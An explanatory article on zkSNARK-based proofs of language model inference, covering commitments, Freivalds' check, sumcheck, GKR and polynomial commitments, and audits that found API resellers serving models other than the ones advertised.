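# Using zkSNARKs to prove which language model answered, and how well it performs

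## What is a zkSNARK, and what could it prove about a hosted model?

A zkSNARK, or zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, is a short cryptographic proof that a computation had a certain result. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the computation, and it doesn't reveal the computation's secret inputs. Researchers have applied related techniques to neural networks since 2017, and more recently to large language models. With such a proof, a user could check which model wrote a reply without the company that runs the model having to reveal it.

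### How a hosted model produces a reply

A language model consists of a program and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the program multiplies numerical representations of these tokens by the weights, layer after layer, and produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, for example, has 64 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. A decoding rule then picks the next token. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score; otherwise the software draws at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The software adds the new token to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a special stop token or the reply reaches a length limit.

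With a hosted model, all of this happens on the provider's servers. The client sends a prompt and gets text back. Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that the client cannot tell from that text which model ran, whether the provider stored the weights at a lower precision than it advertised, whether the answer stopped early, or whether the random draws were made honestly. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) also considers cheating by parties other than the provider, such as a routing service that secretly swaps in another model to save money or an attacker who tampers with the token stream.

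A zkSNARK lets a client check which model answered without seeing the weights or rerunning the model. The most direct check would be for the provider to hand over the weights so the client could rerun the model and compare the outputs, but many developers refuse to release their weights, and few clients own the hardware to run a large model.

### Prover, verifier, statement and witness

In a zkSNARK, the prover makes a proof and the verifier checks it. Here the provider is the prover, and the verifier is the client, an auditor or a regulator. Both know the statement, which is the public claim to be proved, but only the prover knows the witness, the secret values that make the statement true. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this division to a hosted model, with the prompt and output public and the weights part of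 the witness.

To prove anything about the model, the two parties first have to write it as an arithmetic circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions, multiplications and similar operations. Three algorithms then do the work:

- Key generation takes the circuit and produces two public keys, one for proving and one for verifying.
- Proving takes the proving key, the public values and the witness, and produces the proof.
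- Verification takes the verifying key, the public values and the proof, and returns "accept" or "reject".

The witness is not among the inputs to verification. A client can therefore check a computation on weights that it never receives.

### What the words in the name mean

An everyday test has most of the properties of a zkSNARK. Suppose a woman claims she can taste the difference between two brands of cola, and a friend doubts it. The friend tosses a coin out of her sight, pours the brand it selects, and asks her which it is. They do this twenty times.

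If she can tell the brands apart, she names all twenty cups correctly and the friend is convinced. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement passes the check in this way. If she cannot tell them apart, she has to guess each one, and her chance of getting all twenty right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Soundness means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability.

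The friend also learns nothing about how she does it. He knew which brand was in each cup before she spoke, so he could have written the record of a successful session without her. Cryptographers call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced an equally convincing record without the secret, because such a record cannot contain any information about the secret. The test is also succinct. Twenty cups take a few minutes, and the number of cups depends on how sure the friend wants to be, not on how much effort went into training her palate.

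For a hosted model, zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the fact that the statement is true. A client can still infer things about the model from its replies, which are part of the statement. Solberg's own system, Sable, is not zero-knowledge, and each of its proofs exposes a small random sample of the weights in encoded form. Solberg calculates that a client could reconstruct every weight from about 19,000 proofs, and so restricts Sable to models whose weights are already public.

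"Non-interactive" means that the verifier doesn't have to take part while the proof is made, unlike the friend in the cola test, who has to be present to toss the coin. The tosses must be unpredictable, because the woman could prepare her answers if she knew them in advance. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced the usual solution in 1986. It replaces the coin with a hash function, a procedure that turns any data into a short string that nobody can predict without running it. The prover feeds everything it has fixed so far into the hash function and treats the output as the verifier's next challenge, so it cannot learn a challenge before fixing the data that the challenge will test. The resulting proof is a single file that anyone can check later.

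A cheating prover who needs no live verifier can try repeatedly in private, and a computer would soon beat odds of one in a million. Practical systems therefore need a far smaller error. For Sable, Solberg derives an error of 2⁻¹⁰³, counting some extra work deliberately imposed on the prover. The cheat's chance of success grows at most in proportion to the number of hash function evaluations, so after a trillion evaluations it would be only about one in 10¹⁹. The calculation treats the hash function as perfectly random, a standard idealization in cryptography.

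The word "argument" is a similar qualification. Strictly, an argument withstands only cheats with realistic computing power, whereas a "proof" withstands even those with unlimited computing power, but most of the literature calls both of them proofs. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must actually possess a witness, which is a stronger claim than that a witness exists. The difference matters when the weights have to be a particular set of weights.

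### Commitments

A toy model with two weights, 3 and 5, multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. A client sends the inputs 2 and 4, and the provider returns 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26. If the provider then proves only that it knows two weights that turn 2 and 4 into 26, the proof is valid but nearly useless, because the provider could have used other weights that also give 26, such as 13 and 0 or 1 and 6.

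A commitment closes this gap. It is a short value that the provider computes from the weights and publishes in advance. It should be binding, so that the provider cannot find a second set of weights that matches the published value. If the weights are secret, it should also be hiding, so that nobody can work back from the value to the weights. The simplest commitment is a hash of the weights. In the design that Peng and colleagues describe, the circuit hashes the weights in the witness, compares the result with the published hash, and then applies the model to the input. The proof covers all three steps. A provider that had committed to 3 and 5 could not switch to 13 and 0, because the hashes would differ.

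The commitment is also why the proof must be a proof of knowledge. A hash may be only 256 bits long, while a large model has billions of weights, so a vast number of possible weight sets share each hash. For almost any reply, at least one of those sets would presumably produce it, so the client would learn nothing from a proof that suitable weights merely exist. But in practice nobody can find a different set of weights with the same hash, so a provider that proves it knows weights matching both the hash and the reply must be using the weights it committed to.

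### The exchange in four steps

With a commitment in place, the exchange between provider and client runs as follows.

1. The provider publishes a commitment C_W to the weights W. It does this once, when it releases the model.
2. The client sends a prompt x.
3. The provider runs the model and returns the reply y together with a proof.
4. The client runs the verification algorithm on C_W, x, y and the proof, and accepts the reply only if the check succeeds.

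The client has to get C_W from somewhere other than the server that answers. Otherwise, the server could send a new commitment with each reply, matching whatever model it had just used. Solberg assumes a public registry that lists the commitment with the model's release. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and recompute the commitment, so nobody needs to trust the registry. For a closed-weight model, whose weights the developer keeps secret, the commitment shows that the same weights produced every reply, but it cannot by itself show that they belong to the model the developer advertises.

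The claim that the provider proves in the third step fits in one line:

y = F(W, x, r)

The symbols have these meanings:

- W is the set of weights. It is secret for a closed-weight model, and C_W fixes it in either case.
- x is the prompt as a sequence of tokens. It includes any system prompt, meaning instructions that the provider places ahead of the client's own text. The client must see the full sequence, since a proof about a prompt with a hidden beginning is a proof of a different statement.
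- r is the sampling seed, a number that determines every random draw. The provider must not be free to choose it, or it could try seeds until it found a reply it liked. In Sable the client contributes a random number, and a hash of that number, the commitment, the prompt and the decoding settings gives r. Under greedy decoding r has no effect.
- y is the reply, again as a sequence of tokens.
- F is the published procedure that turns the other inputs into a reply. It covers the model's architecture, its arithmetic, the choice of each token and the rule for stopping.

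Without the stopping rule, a provider could cut a reply short and still prove that the model generated every token in it from the prompt. Solberg therefore requires that the reply end either at a stop token or at the agreed maximum length, and that no stop token occur earlier.

F must also always give the same output for the same inputs, down to the last bit. Ordinary language models do not meet this condition because their rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. Sable therefore proves the output of an integer model, a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the client's replies must come from that version.

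### Three meanings of "quality guarantee"

A client who asks for a guarantee of quality may want to know that the named model ran, that it reached a stated score on some test, or that a given answer is right. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

A proof of inference proves the statement y = F(W, x, r), meaning that the committed model ran on the given prompt and produced the given reply. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable inference. It guarantees quality only indirectly, because the user still needs separate evidence that the committed model is good.

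To show that a model reached a stated score, the provider needs further proofs. In what the same survey calls verifiable testing, the public values include a test set with its correct answers and a threshold. The circuit checks the weights against their commitment, runs the model on the test items, computes the score and compares it with the threshold. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, object that users must take the benchmark results of closed models at face value. In their system, a developer makes an inference proof for each item in a dataset and combines the proofs into an evaluation attestation, a proof that a committed model reached a stated score on a stated test set. Without a link between this attestation and later replies, a provider could attest one model's score and answer with another, or prove which committed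 model answered without showing how well it performs. Their system also checks later replies against the same hash of the weights, so the client knows that the model that answered also earned the score.

Neither kind of proof establishes that a given answer is right. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and the committed model replies "Sydney", the provider can still produce a valid proof for that reply, because the statement y = F(W, x, r) concerns only what the model computes. An attested score does not show whether a particular answer is right either. A model that scores 90% on a test gets one question in ten wrong, and its proofs do not distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones. To find out whether an answer is true, a client has to check the answer itself, for example in an atlas.

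Researchers also work on verifiable training, in which a developer proves that the weights were produced by running a declared training procedure on committed data. This proof is evidence of where a model came from, but not of how well it performs or which model is answering a particular client.

### Where the idea came from

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proof systems in 1985. In their theory, an untrusted prover with unlimited computing power convinces a verifier with modest power by answering its questions. The theory led to deep results about which problems are hard, but a real company does not have unlimited computing power. In *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies*, Kalai (2018) traces how this work became relevant to the practical problem of handing a computation from a weak device to a stronger machine without having to trust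 it.

*Delegating computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) introduced a protocol, known as GKR, for proofs that an ordinary server could produce. The server runs the computation and proves the result layer by layer, exchanging messages with the client. The client's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input.

Neural networks also consist of layers, and *SafetyNets* (Ghodsi, Gu and Garg, 2017) used this similarity to build proofs for networks of three and four layers. The proofs were meant to catch a cloud provider that runs a simpler and less accurate network than the client ordered. SafetyNets was still interactive, and it supported only networks whose non-linear steps were simple enough to write as arithmetic. It also lacked zero knowledge, but didn't need it because the client supplied the network and had nothing to learn from the proof. Secrecy became a requirement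 when researchers turned to providers that own their models.

Over the next five years, researchers moved on to decision trees and larger image classifiers. In 2022, they built a zkSNARK for one such classifier, MobileNet v2. By then there were many proof systems, most of them designed for other uses. In *The Cost of Intelligence*, Cao, Cosby and colleagues (2023) ran the same family of small networks through six of these systems to find the time and memory bottlenecks, and used the results to argue for a prover built specifically for machine learning.

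Language models came next. They are much larger than the earlier networks and use operations such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and does not reduce easily to additions and multiplications. In 2024, zkLLM handled models of the LLaMA-2 family. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduced more efficient ways to prove both the matrix multiplications and the harder steps between them for models such as GPT-2. The work was motivated by the concern that providers may quietly deploy smaller models to cut costs. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) addressed end-to-end proofs of language model inference. In late 2026, two systems, Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, extended such proofs to models with tens and hundreds of billions of weights. Of the two, only FlashProve keeps the weights secret.

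## Why would clients, auditors or regulators want proof of which model answered?

A provider pays for the computation behind every reply, but the client can't observe it. If the price is fixed, the provider earns more when a reply takes less computation. Economists call this a hidden-action problem. It also arises when a garage charges for a new part that the driver can't see.

Clients with ordinary questions might never notice that a provider has substituted a cheaper model, because its answers are often only slightly worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested services that resell access to well-known models. One of them sold access to GPT-4o-mini but returned answers resembling those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 44.61% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.93%. The gap was obvious only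 in competition mathematics, where they scored 14.44% and 3.33% respectively.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. In a forum post titled *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a paying user of Google's coding tool Antigravity asked each model for the most recent date in its training data. Every model listed as Claude answered April 2024, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered January 2025 when the user reached it through Anthropic's software. Language models are often wrong about themselves, so the mismatch does not show that anyone swapped a model.

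### How a service can fall short

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, catalogues the shortcuts that a provider could realistically take to save money:

- serving a smaller or older model, or a distilled one (a model trained on a stronger model's outputs), perhaps only when the servers are busy;
- quantizing the weights more heavily than advertised, which means storing each with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, so its weights fit on one 80-gigabyte chip instead of two;
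- skipping some of the model's layers or, in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token, using fewer of them than it should;
- shortening the context, for example by dropping the earlier turns of a conversation;
- cutting the reasoning that a model writes before its reply, which the client often can't see, or changing the hidden system prompt;
- letting a small model draft the reply and omitting the large model's check of the draft;
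- returning a stored answer to an earlier request that was similar.

A reseller has further options because it can forward each request to any model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers mixed routing, in which a reseller sends some requests to the advertised model and the rest to a different one. Song thinks none of the listed shortcuts can be detected from the visible text alone if the provider uses them on only a small share of requests.

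### What audits have found

Open-weight models are the easiest to audit, because anyone with enough hardware can run the genuine model and compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. They audited 31 endpoints across nine companies, where an endpoint is one model served by one company, for less than a dollar per audit. For each endpoint, they collected about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts, and did the same with Meta's published weights. Their test compares replies character by character and flags an endpoint if its replies differ from the genuine model's by more than replies from the same source differ from each other.

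Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed. Perplexity failed on all four models, Amazon on three, Groq on two, and Fireworks and Replicate on one each. These failures are very unlikely to be due to chance, because each run of the test had at most a 1% probability of flagging a faithful endpoint, and an endpoint failed only if at least half of ten runs flagged it. Gao and colleagues also accepted either of two common precisions as genuine, so a provider did not fail just for storing weights at 16 bits instead of 32. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and state that the company did not know of the work before its release.

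Zhang and colleagues studied "shadow APIs", services that resell access to closed-weight models without documenting where their replies come from, often in places where the developer doesn't sell. Starting from papers at two 2024 conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. They then searched more widely and found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

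Zhang and colleagues bought access to eight models from each of three services and tested them by fingerprinting, which sends chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the advertised one, and another three matched the right model only loosely. The method was right 96% of the time on servers whose true model the researchers knew, so a handful of the 24 results could be wrong, but not most of the failures.

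Resellers have practical as well as financial reasons to switch models. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes a network of vendors that sell American models to developers in China at deep discounts. According to Okta's *free tokens for sale*, some sellers connect to models from several providers so they can keep operating when a provider closes their accounts.

### Fraud, bugs and engineering choices

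None of these results proves fraud. The same test result can come from a deliberate model swap, a bug, or an undisclosed engineering choice that the provider considers harmless.

By the measure Gao and colleagues used, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the genuine model as GPT-3.5-Turbo was. Its replies also varied too little. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, the genuine model gave different publishers and years across samples, while Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year in all three. Altered weights could cause this, but so could a server that did not apply the client's setting for how random the replies should be. At the time, only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimization that changes a model's replies. Together AI mentioned quantization, and Fireworks mentioned reusing stored answers.

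The shadow API results are just as hard to interpret. In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which cost-cutting does not easily explain. The largest loss of accuracy came from endpoints whose fingerprints matched the advertised model. The official Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, while three resellers' versions averaged 36.95%. All three agreed with the official model's answers at nearly the same rate, about 49.6%, so they may have shared a supplier or a fault. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone cannot establish the cause, and they make no claim about what the operators intended.

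A proof of inference would help a client work out why a model's answers are poor. The wrong weights cannot produce a valid proof, whether the provider swapped them out of greed or misconfigured a server. If the proof was valid and the answers were still poor, the client could rule out substitution and check the prompt, the settings or the model itself. A provider that wanted to serve a 4-bit version could commit to that version and advertise it as such. The proof would not show why a provider used the wrong weights, but a client who only wants the advertised model doesn't need to know.

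### Why a contract, a log or a receipt is not enough

A contract can name the model and provide for damages, but the client must discover a breach before it can enforce the contract. The provider's log is poor evidence, since a server that ran a small model can just as easily record the name of a large one. A signed receipt has the same weakness because, as Song points out, the signer is the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. A published hash of the weights does not by itself show that the provider used those weights for a particular request, as the essay *the unverifiable model trust optimisation* notes.

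Signatures can settle a narrower dispute. Suppose a client buys access to a developer's model through a reseller, and the developer signs each reply together with the prompt and the model's name. The reseller could not then pass off another model's reply as the developer's. The client would not need a zkSNARK but would have to trust the developer. The signature gives little assurance if the client suspects the developer or an intruder on the developer's servers. The blog post *verifiable ai inference* (2026) therefore treats a signature as a lesser goal than a proof.

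### Who would use a proof

The most obvious users are paying clients, especially those who reach a model through a routing service. *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects such clients to check that they received the model they paid for. Researchers have a similar interest, because a paper that attributes results to GPT-5 is misleading if another model produced them. People who receive a model's output second-hand could also use the proof. *verifiable ai inference* describes a code review that comes with a proof of which model wrote it, so that others can rely on the review without paying to repeat it.

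Evaluators need to know that the model they tested is the model the public gets. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, calls this the client's problem in reverse. Tying the test and later replies to one commitment, as an evaluation attestation does, would show that the same model produced both. Zhang and colleagues tried to get harmful answers from Gemini-2.5-flash by writing requests backwards. On a scale where higher means more harmful, the official model scored 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A safety researcher who had tested a reseller's version would have reported the official model as safer than it is.

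AI laboratories could use proofs to check their own servers. In May 2026 the research organizations FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on how outsiders can obtain trustworthy evidence about AI systems. Its summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), notes that developers have their own reason to want verifiable inference, which is to protect deployed models from insiders and tampering. An intruder who altered the weights or edited the replies could not produce valid proofs for the results. The computer that checks the proofs would not need a copy of the weights, so there would be no extra copy for someone to steal.

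Regulators might want to confirm that a company serves only approved models, or that its chips are running models rather than training new ones. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* includes both goals. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The workshop summary says that rival developers and governments would likewise want credible evidence from one another before agreeing to slow down. A proof of inference shows that a particular reply came from an approved model, but not what the company's other chips were doing at the time, so a regulator would also need some way to account for all the hardware.

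### The case for relying on reputation and audits

One argument against using cryptography is that ordinary testing may be enough to deter cheating. A large provider answers requests from many clients, any of whom might be testing it. If one test has a 5% chance of exposing a cheat, a hundred independent tests have a 99.4% chance. A company that expects to be caught, and to lose customers or pay damages as a result, has little reason to cheat. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* to justify proofs that take much less computation but offer weaker guarantees. Full proofs are also expensive, which strengthens the argument. Constantin reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times the GPU time of running the model normally, so a client worried about being overcharged for a reply would have to pay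 many times its price to check.

This case is persuasive for everyday use of an established provider. Four of the nine companies that Gao and colleagues audited passed every test, and neither audit shows a developer substituting models on its own service, though neither looked for that. Gao and colleagues tested only open-weight models, and Zhang and colleagues used the developers' official services as the baseline. Clients of closed-weight models have no independent copy to compare with, so they depend most on the provider's word and ordinary audits help them least.

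Deterrence also works only if someone can be punished. Of the 17 shadow APIs, 15 belonged to anonymous individuals, and four had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. An established company has more to lose, but it can blame a failed test on a bug, which the test can't rule out. It might also recognize the auditors' queries and use the advertised model only for those, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test whose queries are hard to tell from ordinary ones. Damage to the provider's reputation would not deter an intruder on its servers.

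Gao and colleagues point out that proofs work only if the provider agrees to supply them. A reseller that swaps models will not volunteer them. Proofs would mainly let honest providers distinguish themselves, but they would put pressure on other providers only if clients or regulators began to refuse replies without proofs.

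## How can a client check billions of multiplications without redoing them?

Almost all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In each layer of Qwen2.5-32B, for example, one step multiplies the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token) by a matrix of weights with 5,120 rows and 27,648 columns. For a text of 4,096 tokens, this step alone takes about 580 billion multiplications. Few clients could repeat them, but checking a matrix product takes far less work than computing it.

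A model writes its reply one token at a time, but the prover can process the finished text all at once. Each position depends only on the text before it, so a single pass over the prompt and reply gives the same scores as the original generation. Solberg proves replies this way, and Gailly and colleagues also certify the finished sequence instead of re-creating its generation inside the proof. In a single pass, the activations form one large matrix with a row for each token.

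### Freivalds' check

Take three small matrices, written row by row:

- A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

The prover claims that C = AB. Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so the top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check such a claim without recomputing the entries. The verifier picks a random vector r and tests whether Cr = A(Br). With r = (1, 2):

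- Br = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23)
- A(Br) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143)
- Cr = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143)

The two sides agree. The check needs fewer multiplications because it only multiplies matrices by vectors, never by other matrices. For the step in Qwen2.5-32B, it takes about 276 million multiplications, roughly 2,100 times fewer than computing the product.

If the prover changes the 50 in C to 51, Cr becomes (63, 145) and the check fails. But a prover who knows r in advance can cheat, for example by replacing the first row of C with (21, 21), which still gives 21 + 42 = 63. So the verifier must draw r only after the prover has fixed C. If it draws each entry of r from p possible values, using the arithmetic described below, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p.

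Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, so it is not enough for a hosted model. One matrix contains weights, which may be secret. The activations are also too numerous to send. Across the 64 layers, the outputs of this one step come to more than seven billion numbers. The client needs a check that works without receiving any of the matrices.

### Turning a matrix into a polynomial

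Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime, and keeps only the remainder after division by p. If p is 1,009, then 600 + 500 = 91. Division also works. Since 2 × 505 leaves a remainder of 1, multiplying by 505 is the same as dividing by 2. Numbers never grow beyond a fixed size, and there are no rounding errors.

The whole method depends on the fact that two different one-variable polynomials of degree d over a finite field can agree at no more than d points. If the field has p elements, comparing the polynomials at one random point therefore shows that they differ with probability at least 1 − d/p.

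To use this property, the prover and verifier treat each matrix as a polynomial called its multilinear extension. For a 2 × 2 matrix M, with rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the extension is

M̃(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)M₀₀ + (1 − x)y M₀₁ + x(1 − y)M₁₀ + xy M₁₁

When x and y are 0 or 1, three of the four terms vanish and the formula returns an entry of the matrix. The formula also gives values at all other points in the field. For the three matrices above, it simplifies to

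- Ã(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y
- B̃(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y
- C̃(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

At the point (2, 3), C̃ is 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100. The matrix has no row 2 or column 3, so this value is a weighted sum of all four entries, and changing any one of them would change it. For larger matrices, C̃ has one variable for each bit of the binary row and column numbers, so a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 24 variables.

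### A sumcheck on the same matrices

The extensions obey the same rule as the matrices themselves:

C̃(x, y) = Ã(x, 0)B̃(0, y) + Ã(x, 1)B̃(1, y)

At (2, 3), the right-hand side is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. A verifier can check such a sum without computing its terms by using sumcheck, a protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced in the early 1990s. With p = 1,009, it works as follows.

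1. The prover fixes C. The verifier draws the random point (2, 3), and the claim to check is C̃(2, 3) = 100.
2. The prover replaces the 0 and 1 in the sum with a variable X and sends the polynomial g(X) = Ã(2, X)B̃(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X), multiplied out as 40 + 18X + 2X².
3. The verifier checks that g has degree at most 2 and that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier draws another random value, 4, and calculates g(4) = 144.
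5. The prover sends Ã(2, 4) = 9 and B̃(4, 3) = 16. The verifier confirms that 9 × 16 = 144 and still has to check these two values against the committed matrices.

The verifier has reduced a claim about a whole matrix product to a claim about one value from each matrix. Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so larger matrices take more rounds. Checking the product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes 12 rounds, and the prover sends three numbers in each round.

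Suppose the prover again changes the 50 in C to 51. Then C̃(2, 3) is 106, and the true g fails the third step because g(0) + g(1) = 100. The prover could instead send h(X) = 46 + 9X + 5X², which passes because h(0) + h(1) = 46 + 60 = 106. But h agrees with g only at X = 1 and X = 2. At X = 4, h gives 162 while the true matrices give 144, so the prover would have to lie about one of those matrices in the last step.

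The prover goes undetected if the verifier draws 1 or 2, which has a probability of 2/1,009. It would also have gone undetected if the wrong C̃ and the right one had agreed at the random point chosen at the start. That adds at most another 2/1,009, so the total is at most about 0.4%. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, the same reasoning gives a bound of 48/p, so a real system needs a much larger field. Solberg stores the model's numbers modulo a 31-bit prime, which suits computer hardware, but draws the random values for sumcheck from an extended field of about 2¹²⁴ elements. The bound is then about 2 in 10³⁶ for each product.

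### What the matrix protocol costs

Justin Thaler introduced this use of sumcheck for matrices in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (2013). The prover multiplies the matrices by any method, then does a little extra work. For example, to fix x = 2 in Ã, it combines the two rows of A into one: −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6). It folds the columns of B into (8, 10) in the same way, leaving only the short sum 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 to check. For n × n matrices, folding takes roughly n² multiplications, compared with n³ for ordinary matrix multiplication.

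*Lecture 5*, a set of slides on the protocol, reports that multiplying two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices by the schoolbook method took 18.23 seconds. The proof took the prover another 0.13 seconds and the verifier 0.30 seconds, and required 288 bytes of messages. A language model provider would face a larger relative overhead, because AI chips multiply low-precision numbers far faster than elements of a large field, and a full proof covers much more than matrix products.

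Qu and colleagues found that folding takes up most of the prover's time in this protocol. Their matrices are padded with many zeros to bring the dimensions up to powers of two, and quantization makes the remaining entries small numbers. They replaced most multiplications with additions by skipping the zeros and calculating common products in advance. They estimate that this makes the protocol almost ten times faster.

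### From the output back to the prompt

In a language model, A usually contains the activations from an earlier step, which the client doesn't have. But the claim Ã(2, 4) = 9 has the same form as the original claim, C̃(2, 3) = 100. If A is the product of earlier activations and another weight matrix, a second sumcheck turns the claim about A into one claim about those activations and one about that weight matrix.

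The GKR protocol chains these checks together, starting with a claim about the model's output and working backwards one layer at a time to the prompt. The client knows the prompt, so it can check the final claim, which is about the prompt, itself. Each matrix product also leaves a claim about one value of a weight polynomial, such as B̃(4, 3) = 16. Steps such as softmax and rounding fit into the same chain but need lookup arguments, which prove that values appear in a fixed table.

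Several steps may use the same activations, as when a layer computes queries, keys and values for attention. The verifier then has several claims about one matrix. It multiplies each claim by a random number, adds the results and uses one more sumcheck to reduce the total to a single claim.

GKR originally described a computation as layers of gates, each of which adds or multiplies two numbers from the layer before. This is awkward for neural networks because, as Qu and colleagues explain, the weights enter with the input, so the circuit needs many extra gates to carry them to the layers that use them. Later versions let a gate read directly from the input. But *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) argues that GKR is still too general for matrix products, because a prover that works gate by gate can take many times as long as the multiplication itself. Systems for language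 models therefore keep GKR's backward chain but use Thaler's protocol for the matrix products.

Working backwards also saves memory. For a 16,384-token text, Solberg's prover must commit to about 600 billion intermediate values, too many to hold in memory at once. The prover goes through the model once to commit to them and again to prove them. It recomputes values as needed and never holds more than one layer's worth.

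### Polynomial commitments

The verifier still has to check that B̃(4, 3) = 16 for the weights the provider committed to. For this, the provider uses a polynomial commitment, a short value that fixes a whole polynomial. The verifier can later name any point, and the provider "opens" the commitment there by sending the polynomial's value with a proof that it is correct. An ordinary hash of the weights would not help, because the verifier would need every weight to recompute it.

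One family of polynomial commitments uses elliptic curves. The prover combines the polynomial's coefficients into a point on a curve. Finding another polynomial that gives the same point would require solving the discrete logarithm problem, which is believed to be infeasible for ordinary computers. The best-known scheme, KZG, has very short opening proofs but needs a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from a secret number and then destroys the number. Anyone who kept it could forge proofs, so clients couldn't trust a setup that the provider ran alone. Usually many people contribute to the secret, and the setup is safe as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

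Hash-based schemes combine two older ideas, Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees. A Reed–Solomon code adds redundancy to data by treating it as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluating that polynomial at more points than it has coefficients. The four weights in B become 5 + 6X + 7X² + 8X³, which the prover might evaluate at eight points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than three points, so changing even one weight changes at least five of the eight values. The prover then builds a Merkle tree by hashing each value, hashing the results in pairs, and repeating until a single hash remains, which is the commitment. To reveal one value, the prover sends it with the few hashes that connect it to the top of the tree.

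To open the commitment, the prover repeatedly folds the encoded values, much as it folded the matrices in sumcheck, until only one number remains. The verifier checks random positions to confirm that each folded version follows from the one before. It must also reject commitments to values that are not close to any valid encoding. Solberg's verifier checks 153 random positions in each block of weights. Every check adds data and hashes to the proof, so hash-based proofs are large.

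| Type of commitment | Examples | Proof size | Trusted setup | Quantum resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves with a secret setup | KZG, HyperKZG | Smallest | Yes | No |
| Elliptic curves without one | Bulletproofs, Hyrax, Dory | Small to moderate | No | No |
| Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees | FRI, BaseFold, Ligero | Largest | No | Believed so |

In practice, hash-based proofs are much larger than proofs that use the large field of an elliptic curve, although these figures come from different models. Qu and colleagues' elliptic-curve proofs for GPT-2, which has about 125 million weights, take up 101 kilobytes. Solberg's hash-based proofs for models with 30 to 33 billion weights take up 111 to 500 megabytes. FlashProve, which is also hash-based, needs only about 18.8 megabytes per request.

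A large quantum computer could solve the discrete logarithm problem and so forge proofs in either elliptic-curve family. Nobody knows of a comparable attack on good hash functions. Hash-based schemes are also faster because their field elements can fit into a single machine word, whereas elliptic-curve schemes need elements of around 256 bits. For smaller models, short proofs may matter more. Benno and colleagues built on a system that used Dory but switched to HyperKZG, accepting a trusted setup to get short openings. They consider Dory worthwhile only for more than 2²⁶ (about 67 million) committed values.

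### Removing the conversation

So far, the verifier has had to supply random values during the proof. The Fiat–Shamir transform removes this need by replacing those values with hashes. In the example, the prover would hash the commitments, the statement, the point (2, 3) and the coefficients of g, and use the result in place of the verifier's 4.

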